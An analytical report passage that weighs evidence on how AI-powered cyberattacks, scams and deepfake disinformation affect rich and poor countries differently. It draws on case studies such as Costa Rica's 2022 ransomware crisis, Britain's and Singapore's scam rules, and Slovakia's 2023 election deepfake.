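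Most of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms in Reuters' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reported sharp increases in breaches in October, many of them between 30% and 100%. However, The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) notes that Sophos and Huntress saw no increase over the year before, and that severe breaches held steady at Rapid7 while its total rose 41%. Part of the surge therefore consisted of minor intrusions. These firms also benefit when customers worry, so reports that some turned down paying work are harder to dismiss than their breach counts.

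A shortage like this should hurt poorer countries more, though nobody has measured whether it did. Firms tend to serve clients with standing contracts first, and a university in Malawi is less likely to have one than a bank in Frankfurt. A government team can help those without contracts only if the country has trained one. Some developers also give defenders, mostly in rich countries, early access to their strongest models.

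Reuters drew its data from the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan, so the survey can't show what happened to victims elsewhere. The victims Sygnia turned away included American and European companies, so money did not guarantee help. One of the American companies tried to pay its ransom instead, but the gang said it was too busy and asked the company to wait.

### Costa Rica in 2022

A slow recovery can be very expensive for a small country. In April 2022 the Conti ransomware gang attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry, and the country's online tax and customs systems went down. The government refused to pay. In May a new president declared a national emergency, and at the end of the month another gang attacked the public health service, whose staff went back to paper. Estimated losses were 2.4% of GDP, or more than $1.5 billion.

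That estimate is rough. A container that clears customs after three weeks in port loses only part of its value, and some companies will have made up missed sales later in the year. But even a quarter of the estimate would be a severe loss from attacks on a few government networks.

Costa Rica also complicates the idea that weak institutions cause the damage. It is a stable democracy that scores above the world average on the Corruption Perceptions Index, but it lacked the cybersecurity capacity needed to restore a customs database. A country can lack that capacity while being well governed in most other ways.

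The case shows how much one country can lose when a few central systems fail together and stay down. It involved no AI agents, so it can't show how much AI adds. Attackers in 2026 could run many such attempts at once.

### Where there is more to attack

The biggest dollar losses may still fall on rich targets. On the day Sygnia was turning clients away, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, several times Costa Rica's estimated loss. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the ARTEX attackers targeted 19 American organisations in a single operation, in fields such as semiconductors, defence and finance. These were attractive targets because they hold secrets that few organisations in poorer countries have.

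Exposure and recovery can therefore pull in opposite directions. For attacks that interrupt a service, a rough formula is:

*damage = successful attacks × loss per day × days until recovery*

The first two terms tend to be higher in richer countries because they are more exposed. Weak institutions mainly raise the third. In the invented example below, the rich country suffers three successful attacks a year and restores service in a day, while the poor country suffers one and takes ten days.

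| Invented scenario | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | $500 billion | $50 billion |
| Loss per day of outage | $50 million | $10 million |
| Before AI | 3 × $50m × 1 = $150m | 1 × $10m × 10 = $100m |
| AI doubles successful attacks | $300m (0.06% of GDP) | $200m (0.4% of GDP) |
| Poor country's recovery also slows to 15 days | $300m (0.06% of GDP) | $300m (0.6% of GDP) |

Before AI, the rich country loses more money than the poor country but a smaller share of its income. When AI doubles the number of successful attacks, damage doubles in both. It triples in the poor country only if recovery also slows there, for instance because responders are busy with other clients. A shortage of responders is therefore one of the few ways the increase in attacks, and not just existing weaknesses, could widen the gap between countries.

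AI may also change whom attackers bother with. An attack is worthwhile when:

*chance of success × value of the target > cost of the attack*

Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of stealing a bank's data, worth $1 million to him, and a 50% chance of stealing a poor university's data, worth $2,000. On average, he would gain $10,000 from attacking the bank and $1,000 from attacking the university, before costs. If an attack takes $5,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time, only the bank is worth attacking, but if AI agents cut the cost to $500, the university becomes worth attacking too.

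Many badly defended organisations may have escaped attack until now because they were obscure, and cheap agents would remove that protection. CrowdStrike says ARTEX let a small team pursue more targets than it could have handled manually, which fits this idea. The campaign Kaspersky described against African and Latin American educational institutions also fits, although a person rather than an agent made the first break-in. The Swiss agency reports that the number of AI attack tools openly available online has nearly doubled since October, which should make attacks even cheaper.

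Analysts already expect AI-enabled cyberattacks to hurt poorer regions. *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026), from the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organisation, urges African leaders to be especially vigilant because digital literacy is low and regulation is slow. It draws on a report by the AI developer Anthropic whose case studies of misuse included Kenya, Sudan and Mali. These are sensible grounds for concern, but a handful of cases chosen by one developer can't show that Africa suffered more damage than other places.

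### What cybersecurity capacity predicts

*Cybersecurity Capacity Building*, by Creese, Dutton and colleagues at the University of Oxford, is the best-known attempt to measure the benefits of cybersecurity capacity across countries. It compared 73 countries that had gone through a standard review. The review rates more than fifty aspects of a country's defences, from emergency planning to the training of judges and engineers, on a scale from 1 ("start-up") to 5 ("dynamic").

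In most countries, a team of two to four reviewers visited for three or four days. They held about ten group discussions, each with 5 to 15 people from places such as ministries, police, companies and universities, and scored the country based on what they heard. Reviews in Latin America and the Caribbean used questionnaires instead. Each government then went over its scores with the reviewers until both sides agreed.

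Creese and colleagues asked whether internet users had a better experience in countries with higher capacity scores, as measured by fewer security problems, more freedom of expression and wider use of technology. Most countries scored low, and richer countries scored higher. Higher capacity still went with better outcomes after they adjusted for population, national wealth, the number of internet users and the share of people online.

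That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that capacity reduces the damage from cyberattacks. The outcomes measure ordinary users' experience, so a month-long outage of a customs system would barely affect them. Wider use of technology counts as a success, though it also gives attackers more targets. The data cover each country at only one point in time, so they can't show whether capacity came before or after the good outcomes. The team also finished the work in 2020, before attackers had AI agents.

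Another weakness is that governments have a say in their own scores. A ministry has an incentive to argue for a 3 instead of a 2, and an official who knows that the emergency plan exists only on paper may not tell visitors. If badly governed countries overstate their capacity more than others do, the link between real capacity and good outcomes could be stronger than it appears from the published scores.

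The New Statesman, citing the World Bank's *Finance and Prosperity 2025*, reports that 77% of the emerging and developing economies with the riskiest financial sectors have weak cybersecurity capacity, compared with 12% of high-income countries. The gap mixes the effect of income with the effect of financial risk, because only the first group was selected for having risky financial sectors.

The figure also measures weakness rather than damage. It matters mainly because financial weakness and cyberattacks can make each other worse. A bank that is short of capital may not survive a large theft, and a government that is already rescuing banks has less money to rebuild the banks' computer systems.

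### How corruption weakens defences

Corruption may also make a country's defences weaker than they look on paper, most obviously through purchasing. Suppose a ministry has $1 million for security software, and an official awards the contract to a firm that pays him $150,000. The weak protection that can result does more harm than the loss of the bribe money. The firm won because it paid, so its software may detect very little, and people in the ministry are unlikely to want it tested.

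In November 2023, Ukraine dismissed two senior cyber-defence officials during an inquiry into suspected embezzlement in software purchases. A purchasing scandal is not evidence that the country's defences failed, because overpriced software can still work.

Corruption may also affect what governments buy. A new command centre involves a large contract with room for a kickback. Replacing old keys, installing updates and closing unused accounts takes mostly staff time, which offers much less to steal. Yet in 2026 Britain's agency saw AI agents exploit routine weaknesses of this kind, such as default or missing logins and badly configured systems. The agency says the change is that attacks are now faster, more persistent and cheaper. If so, AI increases the harm from neglected upkeep more than the harm from lacking an expensive product.

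Patronage can weaken a country's response to a cyberattack. If a minister appoints a relative to run the national response team, that person may not know which system to disconnect first, and skilled staff who can't expect promotion will leave for a bank or another country. An office may also run unlicensed software because it has no money for licences or because someone stole the money. Pirated copies may miss security updates, and the office can't easily ask the manufacturer for help after an attack.

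Weaker institutions plausibly make cyberattacks more damaging, but the statistical evidence is mixed. Infected computers are a better indicator of poor defences than of where offenders live, but Garg and Camp found no clear effect of governance on infections after adjusting for other factors. Vergara Cobos found far fewer disclosed incidents in moderately corrupt countries than in highly corrupt ones, though only for 2022, an unusual year. Neither study measured how long systems stayed down, and bad purchases and appointments would probably do most of their harm by prolonging outages.

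In the Greek case, nobody replaced the old keys. An unqualified appointee could have made that mistake, but so could a busy, honest administrator, and an investigator who saw only the breach could not tell which was responsible.

### Have capacity-building programmes reduced damage?

Governments and development banks pay for training, new laws and response teams in poorer countries. Creese and colleagues began their study because they saw little evidence that these programmes work. They found that countries with more capacity do better, but this supports the investment only indirectly, because they did not follow countries before and after a programme. A programme can also raise a country's capacity score by helping it write a strategy that nobody carries out.

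Comparisons between countries can overstate or understate how much a cybersecurity assistance programme helps. Governments that ask for help may already be more competent and determined than their neighbours, so their later success would make the programme look more effective than it was. But many governments invest only after a disaster. A country that builds a response team because of a crippling attack would have both high capacity and a record of heavy damage, which would make the programme look useless or even harmful.

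Hours of downtime would be a better measure than the number of incidents, because that number rises when a new response team starts recording them. Researchers could check every few minutes whether a country's tax portal, customs system and main banking apps respond, without relying on reports from officials or victims. They could then compare countries that receive a programme early with similar countries still waiting for it.

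Researchers need the comparison group because AI attacks are increasing. Suppose essential services in both groups are initially down for an average of 40 hours a year, and two years later the average is 50 hours in the countries with the programme and 80 hours in those still waiting. If the two groups would have had the same downtime without the programme, it prevented about 30 hours a year. Looking at the first group alone would suggest that the programme had failed, since downtime there rose by a quarter. Researchers would also have to decide how to treat planned maintenance. They couldn't exclude every outage that a bank attributes to maintenance, since two of Ghana's banks gave that as the reason for their failures in November.

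## Why do losses to similar scams differ between countries?

Scams rely on a working payment system. In the first half of 2026, victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of reported scams in Singapore, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. In these cases, the banks received genuine instructions from their own customers. How much the victims lose then depends on whether anyone questions, freezes or refunds the payment.

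### Totals, victims and incomes

Scam losses in 2025 were about $117 per person in Singapore and $11 in Britain. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* reports that victims lost S$913.1 million (about $713 million). UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade association, puts losses to authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money, at £576.4 million (about $773 million). The two totals are similar, but Britain has more than eleven times as many people.

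The table adds Kenya and Brazil, whose figures are rough estimates. The GDP shares for Singapore and Britain are calculated from rounded national totals.

| Country | Yearly loss | Loss per case or victim | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2025 | $713 million recorded | $19,100 (average) | 0.12% |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | $773 million recorded | $3,100 (average) | 0.02% |
| Kenya | $0.9–4.3 billion estimated | $840 (median) | 0.8–3.6% |
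| Brazil, 2023 | Over $65 billion estimated | No figure | Over 3% |

Singapore loses the most per case and Brazil loses the most in total, but Kenya and Brazil both lose far more than the other two countries as a share of GDP. Kenya's lower figure is the three-month loss reported in Kinyanjui's *Kenyans lose Sh29.9 billion to cybercrime in three months, new report shows*, multiplied by four to cover a year. Its higher figure is from a 2024 report by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), cited in NTD's *$1 Trillion Lost to Scams Globally in a Year, Report Finds*. GASA also found that the ranking of many countries changes when losses are compared with the size of the economy. Victims lost the most dollars in places like the United States and Switzerland, but Pakistan lost the most relative to its economy.

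A typical loss shows the difference in hardship better than a national total. The median loss in Singapore in early 2026 was S$1,350, or about $1,050. Tech-ish reports a median loss of 108,132 shillings, or about $840, from a survey of 495 Kenyans by the credit bureau TransUnion. The amounts are close, but Singapore's equals about four days of its GDP per head, while Kenya's equals about five months. TransUnion's respondents were probably better off than most Kenyans, so the comparison may overstate what a typical Kenyan victim loses.

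People in poorer countries also seem to lose money more often. Houtti, Roy and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,369 people in 12 countries for *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting*. In South Africa, 25% had lost money to a scam in the past year, compared with 7% in South Korea. Countries with higher national income tended to have fewer victims (rank correlation −0.73). This is better evidence than the totals because everyone answered the same questions, but 12 countries are too few to separate the effect of income from that of good government.

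Some national estimates of scam losses are hard to believe. Houtti and colleagues cite GASA's 2023 estimate that Brazil lost more than 3% of its GDP to scams. That would be roughly as much as the $68 billion that Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates American adults lost in 2025, though Brazil's economy is less than a tenth the size of the US economy.

The Kenyan estimates differ even on the number of victims. In GASA's *State of Scams in Kenya* (2026), 36% of adults had lost money or data. Radio Generation's *Nearly half of Kenyans targeted by mobile phone scams* reports a World Bank survey in which 49% of phone owners had received a scam message or call, but only 2% of all phone owners had sent money. An 18-fold gap is too wide for the loss estimates to be reliable, even though the World Bank asked only about phone scams and GASA also counted stolen data. If 2% of Kenya's roughly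 30 million adults had lost a total of $4.3 billion, each would have lost about $7,000 on average, more than three times the country's annual GDP per person.

A few respondents can also greatly change a national total. GASA's *Measuring What Matters* explains its €4.65 billion estimate for France. In the survey, 129 of 2,410 respondents had lost money, an average of €1,573 each, and GASA scaled this up to the whole adult population. Each victim in the survey therefore represents about 22,500 people, so a single €100,000 loss would account for €2.25 billion, nearly half the total. In 2026 GASA began to discard losses larger than a household's yearly income unless the respondent could explain them, so its older estimates, including those for Kenya and Brazil, deserve less weight than its new ones.

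Police figures, by contrast, can overstate the average loss. Nguyen (2025), in *Singapore scam victims lead Southeast Asia in losses, averaging $2,132 each*, reports a survey average for Singapore that is about a ninth of the police average, probably because many people who lose small amounts, such as $50, never tell the police.

### The path of one payment

Suppose a man phones a retired woman in Singapore, claims to work for her bank and asks about a suspicious card payment. When she says she didn't make it, he passes her to an accomplice who claims to be a government official, accuses her of money laundering and orders her to move her savings to a "safety account". The Singapore police say that 94% of cases involving fake officials follow roughly this script.

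Her phone company could have stopped the call. Singapore's phone companies blocked more than 70 million potential scam calls in the first half of 2026, and the number of scams that began with a phone call fell by 49% from a year earlier. Online platforms can do the same when a scam starts with an advert or a message. In Britain, 66% of cases start online and account for 32% of losses, while the 17% that start by phone or text account for 28%. Platforms could therefore prevent the most cases, though each case that phone companies prevented would save more money on average.

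During the call, her bank's app may show whether the bank is really phoning her. She could also ring the government's scam helpline, which takes about 500 calls a day. She would only try either if she had some doubt, and the second caller's job is to keep her too frightened to check.

When a scam victim orders a transfer, her bank can hold it. Since October 2025, Singapore's main banks have blocked or delayed payments that would take a large sum out of an account with a high balance. If the victim still believes the scammer, Singapore's police can order her bank to restrict her account, a power they used 18 times in its first year. In Britain, bank staff can call the police to the branch, which they did 12,034 times in 2025.

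If the payment goes through, it usually goes to a money mule, someone who lets criminals use his bank account. The receiving bank and the police can freeze any money still in the account. Singapore's police froze S$97.7 million in the first half of 2026, equal to 24% of reported losses. They call this money "recovered", although victims had not necessarily got it back.

Her own bank may then refund her, depending on the country's rules. The last step is prosecution. In those six months, Singapore's police investigated more than 2,900 suspected mules and scammers, and at least 470 faced charges. Most organisers are abroad, some in scam compounds, so these cases probably deter mules more than the people who hire them.

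A victim who can't report a theft loses most of the protection available afterward. Houtti and colleagues found that people in poorer countries were more likely to want to report a scam but not know how (rank correlation −0.82). By the time such a victim finds the right office, the money mule has probably emptied the account that received the money.

### Who pays for a scam?

Britain made refunds for scam victims compulsory in October 2024, and Seers reported in June 2026 that no other country had done so. The rule covers most domestic bank transfers that a criminal tricked someone into making, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for money mules among its own customers. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* explains that victims may have to bear the first £50 or £100, and that firms can refuse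 people who were complicit or particularly careless. The rule doesn't cover foreign transfers or cryptocurrency payments.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written for the British payments regulator, compared the first year of the rule with 2023. The value of scam payments sent through the main instant-payment system fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

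UK Finance reports the opposite trend, a 19% rise in losses in 2025. Both can be right, because Frontier counts a scam when it happens and UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the case. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months to come forward, so many cases closed in 2025 probably began before the rule. Frontier's method is therefore better for comparing the periods before and after the rule. But it can't yet show whether the rule reduced investment scams, the most expensive kind.

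The rule took effect for every bank at once, so Frontier had no comparison group. Its best evidence is that fraud fell most at the firms with the most to lose under the rule. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while none of the five that had received the least cut it by more than 23%. Some of that difference would have appeared without the rule, because firms tend to do better after an unusually bad year.

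Criminals may also have switched to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses through foreign transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that £39 million increase, the increase offset more than half of the £73 million saving.

Banks had worried that customers would grow careless if their losses were refunded. Frontier found no sign of this, but only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so carelessness could still increase as more people learn of it. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms refunded 88% of the losses the rule covers, whereas victims of all authorised fraud got back 61% in 2025. UK Finance correctly objects that refunds leave criminals with the money, so the rule prevents crime only if the cost of refunds pushes banks to block more payments.

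Singapore relies more on delay, with banks imposing a waiting period after a customer raises a transfer limit or changes contact details. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, makes banks and phone companies pay for some phishing losses when they fail to meet specified duties, but it doesn't cover payments that victims authorised themselves.

In the first half of 2026, after the new payment holds began, losses were 17.9% lower than a year earlier, and cases of S$100,000 or more fell by 24.5%. The holds may have helped, but losses had also fallen by 17.9% in 2025, mostly before the holds began. A drop in cryptocurrency taken directly from victims' wallets was also equal to 55% of the latest fall, and holds on bank transfers can't stop that kind of theft.

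Australia has chosen to impose duties on companies instead of guaranteeing refunds to victims. Its Scams Prevention Framework will require banks, phone companies and some online platforms to act against scams, but Choice's *Scams getting worse where new protections won't apply* warns that criminals are moving to contact methods the framework doesn't cover. According to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Continued action critical to combat fraud*, Australians reported losses of A$2.18 billion in 2025, about 30% below the 2022 peak but 7.8% more than in 2024. The fall from the 2022 peak came before the new duties applied, so it can't be attributed to the framework.

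### Does Singapore show that strong institutions fail?

Singapore has a capable government, little corruption and severe penalties for scammers, including caning, yet it recorded about ten times Britain's scam losses per head. Wealth explains only some of the gap, since Singapore's GDP per head is about 1.7 times Britain's. Britain's refund rule may explain a little more, since British losses would be about 27% higher without the 21% reduction. Britain's recorded losses might also double if every victim asked for a refund, because only about half do.

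These three adjustments, multiplied together, explain a gap of about four to one, and the last is generous because many Singaporeans don't report scams either. The British total also excludes payments that victims didn't authorise, such as those made with stolen card details, while Singapore's includes some of them. Adding all £703.4 million of Britain's unauthorised fraud would by itself cut the gap from ten to one to about five to one, but this overcorrects because Singapore's scam figures don't cover every stolen card. Differences in wealth, rules and counting could therefore account for most of the gap, but nobody has measured them well enough to be sure.

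Changes in Singapore's losses over time are more informative than its rank. Losses in the first half of the year fell from S$522.4 million in 2024 to S$410.6 million in 2026, and cases fell by 37%. The government introduced so many measures in that period that no one can tell which of them worked, but the timing suggests a capable state can reduce losses. Singapore is still good evidence against the claim that strong institutions keep losses low. It is much weaker evidence on whether losses would have been higher under a weaker government in the same rich, well-connected city.

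### When the caller claims to be the police

Singaporeans' trust in their institutions may attract scammers. The Star's *Singapore turns tide in evolving fight against scams* (2026) lists this trust, high incomes and heavy internet use as reasons criminals target the country. This is a journalist's untested explanation, but the figures on scammers posing as officials give it some support.

In the first half of 2026, scammers posing as officials took S$90.8 million from 1,363 victims in Singapore, an average of about US$52,000 each. In Britain, scammers posing as police or bank staff took £55.5 million in the whole of 2025, about US$12,400 per case. At those rates, Singapore loses about 21 times as much per person as Britain to this kind of scam, and about nine times as much to scams in general. The British figure excludes scammers posing as government departments. Adding the category that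 includes them, which also covers fake utility companies, lowers the ratio from 21 to about 13.

Trust could explain a wider gap for scams involving fake officials, if it makes people easier to deceive. Age could also explain it, since 41% of Singapore's victims of this scam were 65 or older, and older people often have more savings. Trust can't have changed fast enough to explain the recent swings in cases. Reported cases in Singapore rose by 123.6% in 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026), then fell by 23% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. British cases of scammers posing as police or bank staff fell by 80% between 2021 and 2025. UK Finance attributes the fall to advertising and warnings during payment, which are a more likely cause than a sudden loss of trust in the police.

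Distrust of the police offers little protection against scammers who pose as police, because these scams also rely on fear. Someone who believes the police are corrupt may find a demand for money to drop a case plausible, and may be afraid to go to a station and check. An honest police force can at least tell the public that no officer will ever ask for a money transfer, and expect to be believed.

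There is limited evidence that distrust stops victims from reporting scams. Houtti and colleagues cite earlier research in which distrust of the authorities and fear of blame kept victims from reporting. In their own survey, 57% of South Koreans who reported a scam told the authorities, compared with 16% of South Africans, but across all 12 countries the link between reporting to the authorities and national income was not statistically significant. The survey didn't measure trust. National income had a much clearer link with not knowing where to report, a problem governments can fix by advertising a phone number widely.

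Few people report scams to the authorities anywhere. In Kenya, 7% did. GASA's *State of Scams in Nigeria* (2026) found a rate of 4%, the same as in a survey of 13 Asian markets, some of them rich. But a far larger share of people had lost something in Kenya and Nigeria than in the Asian markets. If the reporting and loss rates are all shares of all adults, at most about a fifth of victims in Kenya or Nigeria told the authorities, compared with up to 44% in the Asian survey. The African figures include people who lost only data, who may have seen less reason to report.

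Willingness to report scams depends on results as well as trust. An earlier GASA survey in Asia, cited by Houtti and colleagues, found that people were more willing to report scams where victims recovered more money. GSMA (2025), the mobile industry's trade body, subtitled its survey of about 500 adults in India "More Reporting, Less Trust in Outcomes". Victims may report because they need a record for the bank, even if they expect nothing from the police.

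Singapore already has a way to test whether trust makes people easier to deceive. About 5,000 people have taken part in a national exercise in which automated calls imitate scammers posing as officials. Researchers could survey volunteers beforehand on how much they trust the police, then see who follows the caller's instructions. Volunteers who expect a test call will be more suspicious than usual, so the calls would have to come weeks after the survey.

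### How much of the loss involves AI?

The clearest official figure comes from the United States. The FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. That is 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported internet crime losses. The share was about 7% for investment scams.

The true share could be higher because victims often can't tell that a chatbot wrote a message, as the FBI acknowledges in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. But some complaints may mention AI only because, for example, a scammer promised profits from a nonexistent "AI trading robot". The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure.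 The group uses the same multiple to allow for unreported crime in general, so its estimate adds no new evidence about AI.

Britain's loss tables don't separate AI fraud from other fraud, and neither do Singapore's main totals. The warnings about deepfakes in UK Finance's report come from a foreword by BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection technology. BioCatch counted 62% more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, but attempts don't always cause losses and may not involve AI. Vendors' counts of deepfakes have the same weakness. A successful deepfake can still cause a very large loss. Houtti and colleagues describe how criminals used an AI-made voice and images of a company's finance chief to get a Hong Kong employee to send them $25.6 million.

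In 2025, reported losses rose by 26% in the United States, 19% in Britain and 7.8% in Australia, but fell by 17.9% in Singapore, even though scammers could use much the same AI tools against people in all four rich countries. The countries' figures cover different things, and gangs that found Singapore harder to rob may have turned to the other three. Still, if AI had been the main influence on losses that year, losses should have moved in the same direction in all four.

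## Does low public trust make AI-made disinformation more damaging?

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread on purpose. Its harm is harder to measure than a scam's, because a voter who believes a fake recording loses no money and might have voted the same way without it. Trust may also play a different role than it does in scams where fraudsters pose as police officers to exploit people's respect for the police. A fake recording of politicians planning to rig an election exploits people's suspicion of politicians.

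### Which countries resist disinformation?

Several comparisons of countries build on a framework that Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020) set out in *Resilience to Online Disinformation*. They consider a country resilient if disinformation reaches few people and those it does reach are less inclined to pass it on. Seven conditions make a country less resilient:

| Part of national life | Conditions that lower resilience |
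|---|---|
| Politics | A polarised society; populist communication |
| News media | Low trust in news; weak public broadcasters; audiences split among many outlets |
| Economy | A large advertising market; heavy use of social media |

Low trust in news can make disinformation more damaging because people who distrust established outlets turn to alternatives, some of which spread falsehoods, and are then less likely to see a correction.

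Humprecht and colleagues measured these conditions in 18 Western democracies and grouped those with similar profiles. The resilient group consists of Canada and 11 countries in northern and western Europe, including Britain and Ireland. Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain form a less resilient group with more polarisation, more populism and less trust in news. The United States is in a group of its own and comes out as the most vulnerable, partly because its huge advertising market rewards people who make up stories for clicks.

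Grouping the countries doesn't show whether the conditions matter, so the team tested that with a survey that asked people whether they had come across completely made-up stories in the past week. Together, the seven conditions explained 83% of the differences between countries in these reports, and people reported fewer made-up stories where trust in news was higher.

That result is weaker than it looks. People who distrust the news may call true stories made up, so distrust could raise the reported number without any extra disinformation. The team also acknowledges that people who believe a false story don't report it. When the team used experts' ratings of disinformation by governments and parties, the conditions explained only 40% of the differences, and trust in news was no longer a significant predictor. Seven sets of random numbers would explain about 41% of the differences among 18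 countries on average. Unless the 40% is already adjusted for this, the framework predicted the experts' ratings no better than chance.

Later tests have complicated the framework. In *Complicating the Resilience Model*, Boulianne, Tenove and Buffie (2022) compared the United States, Britain, France and Canada. They found that using public broadcasters did not build resilience in the short term, and that social media use and left–right ideology better predicted how people encounter and react to misinformation. They also suggest treating Britain as unusually resilient rather than the United States as unusually vulnerable. Chan, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2025) applied the framework to 91,061 people in 46 countries, but they too studied the misinformation people thought they had seen.

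Trust in the media can even make people more exposed to disinformation when a political party controls the outlets they trust. *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* applied the framework to Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. Poles trusted the media most, although the governing party at the time had turned the state broadcaster into its mouthpiece. The framework still counts that trust as resilience. After the researchers added measures of political control over the media and the strength of civil society, Slovakia ranked as the most resilient of the four countries and Hungary as the least.

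All these studies measure how much disinformation a country has or how vulnerable it looks. A distrustful country could have more disinformation than a trusting one without suffering more harm from each new AI-made fake.

### Two predictions about distrust

Distrust could make a fake more damaging because people who already think badly of politicians find accusations against them easier to believe. It could also make a fake less damaging if people have stopped believing recordings of any kind, but then they will ignore true recordings too.

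Both predictions follow from the usual rule for updating a belief (Bayes' rule):

*odds after hearing the recording = odds before × strength of the evidence*

Suppose voters in three invented countries hear a recording of a politician planning to rig an election. Before hearing it, voters in each country had a different view of how likely the accusation was to be true. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely such a recording is to appear if the accusation is true than if it is false. The table shows how much the recording changes voters' belief in the accusation when they consider recordings good evidence (strength 4) and when they know that anyone can fake one (strength 1.5).

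| Belief before | After, if recordings are good evidence | After, if anyone can fake one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (trusting country) | 17% (up 12 points) | 7% (up 2 points) |
| 40% (distrustful country) | 73% (up 33 points) | 50% (up 10 points) |
| 90% (deeply distrustful country) | 97% (up 7 points) | 93% (up 3 points) |

The recording has the most effect in the middle row, because voters in the trusting country find the accusation far-fetched and most voters in the deeply distrustful one already believed it. So distrust of politicians may increase the damage from a fake up to a point and then reduce it. Distrust of recordings reduces the effect of a fake in all three countries, but it also reduces the effect of a real recording.

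Real people also care which side an accusation helps, and the formula leaves that out.

### Evidence from surveys and experiments

Sudan, at war since April 2023, is a severe test of both predictions. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) studied how Sudanese users of X reacted to an AI-made recording in which the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to discuss attacking civilians. An Israeli news presenter shared it as genuine in March 2024. Among 106 of the most-liked replies, 82.1% expressed distrust of the post and 9.4% trust.

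However, few of the doubters had spotted a fake. Only 10.3% of the reasons they gave concerned AI, while 37% concerned the presenter's reputation or motives. In another 16.4%, the doubters accepted the recording and objected only to the presenter's account of it, for example by arguing that the army had good reason to occupy the buildings. They were mostly taking sides, rather than believing or doubting everything. But the most-liked replies on X are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion, and a foreign presenter is easier to dismiss than a local one.

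An institution can also lend its authority to a fake, as happened in Sudan. In March 2024, a member of the public used AI to fake a recording of a rebel commander plotting with civilian politicians. Other people later shared it as authentic, and national television helped to spread it.

*Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) cites research that suggests a vicious circle. Deepfakes lowered people's trust in news on social media, and people who trusted the news media less were more likely to fall for propaganda. If both effects are large and lasting, each fake makes the next one more effective. But the two findings come from separate studies, so they don't show that this happens in any one country.

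Experiments covering several countries are rarer. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) reports an experiment with false news stories in Spain (801 people) and Britain (800), two countries that Humprecht and colleagues put in different groups. Whether ChatGPT or a person had written the stories made no significant difference. *The Cognitive-Affective-Behavioural Structure of Misinformation Resilience* covers three larger experiments on genetically modified crops, climate change and cryptocurrencies, each with between 4,040 and 7,196 participants. They took place in six countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers tested 102 factors that might help people resist misinformation and concluded that 75 mattered. With so many influences on each person, a country's average level of trust probably explains only a little of how well people resist misinformation.

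People in poor countries are not always distrustful. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* cites earlier research in which people in less developed countries trusted the media more. Low income is therefore an unreliable substitute for a direct measure of trust.

The closest test of whether institutional trust changes the damage concerns chatbots instead of false news. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 Chinese users of both Chinese and foreign chatbots. Those with more trust in institutions tended to have a stronger emotional preference for the Chinese model DeepSeek over ChatGPT. A government that steers a domestic chatbot might therefore have most influence over citizens who already trust it. But the participants were mostly young, and the survey didn't measure whether anyone believed a false claim.

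None of these studies showed the same AI-made fake to people with high and low institutional trust and compared its effects. Such a study would have to be large. Suppose a fake shifts opinions by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary) among distrustful people and 0.1 among trusting people. Researchers would need about 12,500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They would need only about 1,400 to detect the average effect of 0.15 across both groups, which helps explain why so many studies report only the average.

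### Four elections

Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023 is the best-known case. Two days before the vote, a fake recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. Tens of thousands of people heard it on social networks and through chain emails, according to *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023). The press freedom group IPI describes it as a still image with poor, unconvincing sound and subtitles. Šimečka and Tódová denied it immediately and fact-checkers backed them up, but Slovak law restricted media coverage of the election in the last days before the vote. Progressive Slovakia then lost to the party of Robert Fico, who opposed military aid to Ukraine.

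Slovaks had little trust in their institutions at the time. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) reports that only 18% trusted their government and that more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. It calls this fertile ground for the fake. But the fake could do less to change the minds of the many people who already believed such stories, like the voters in the bottom row of the table.

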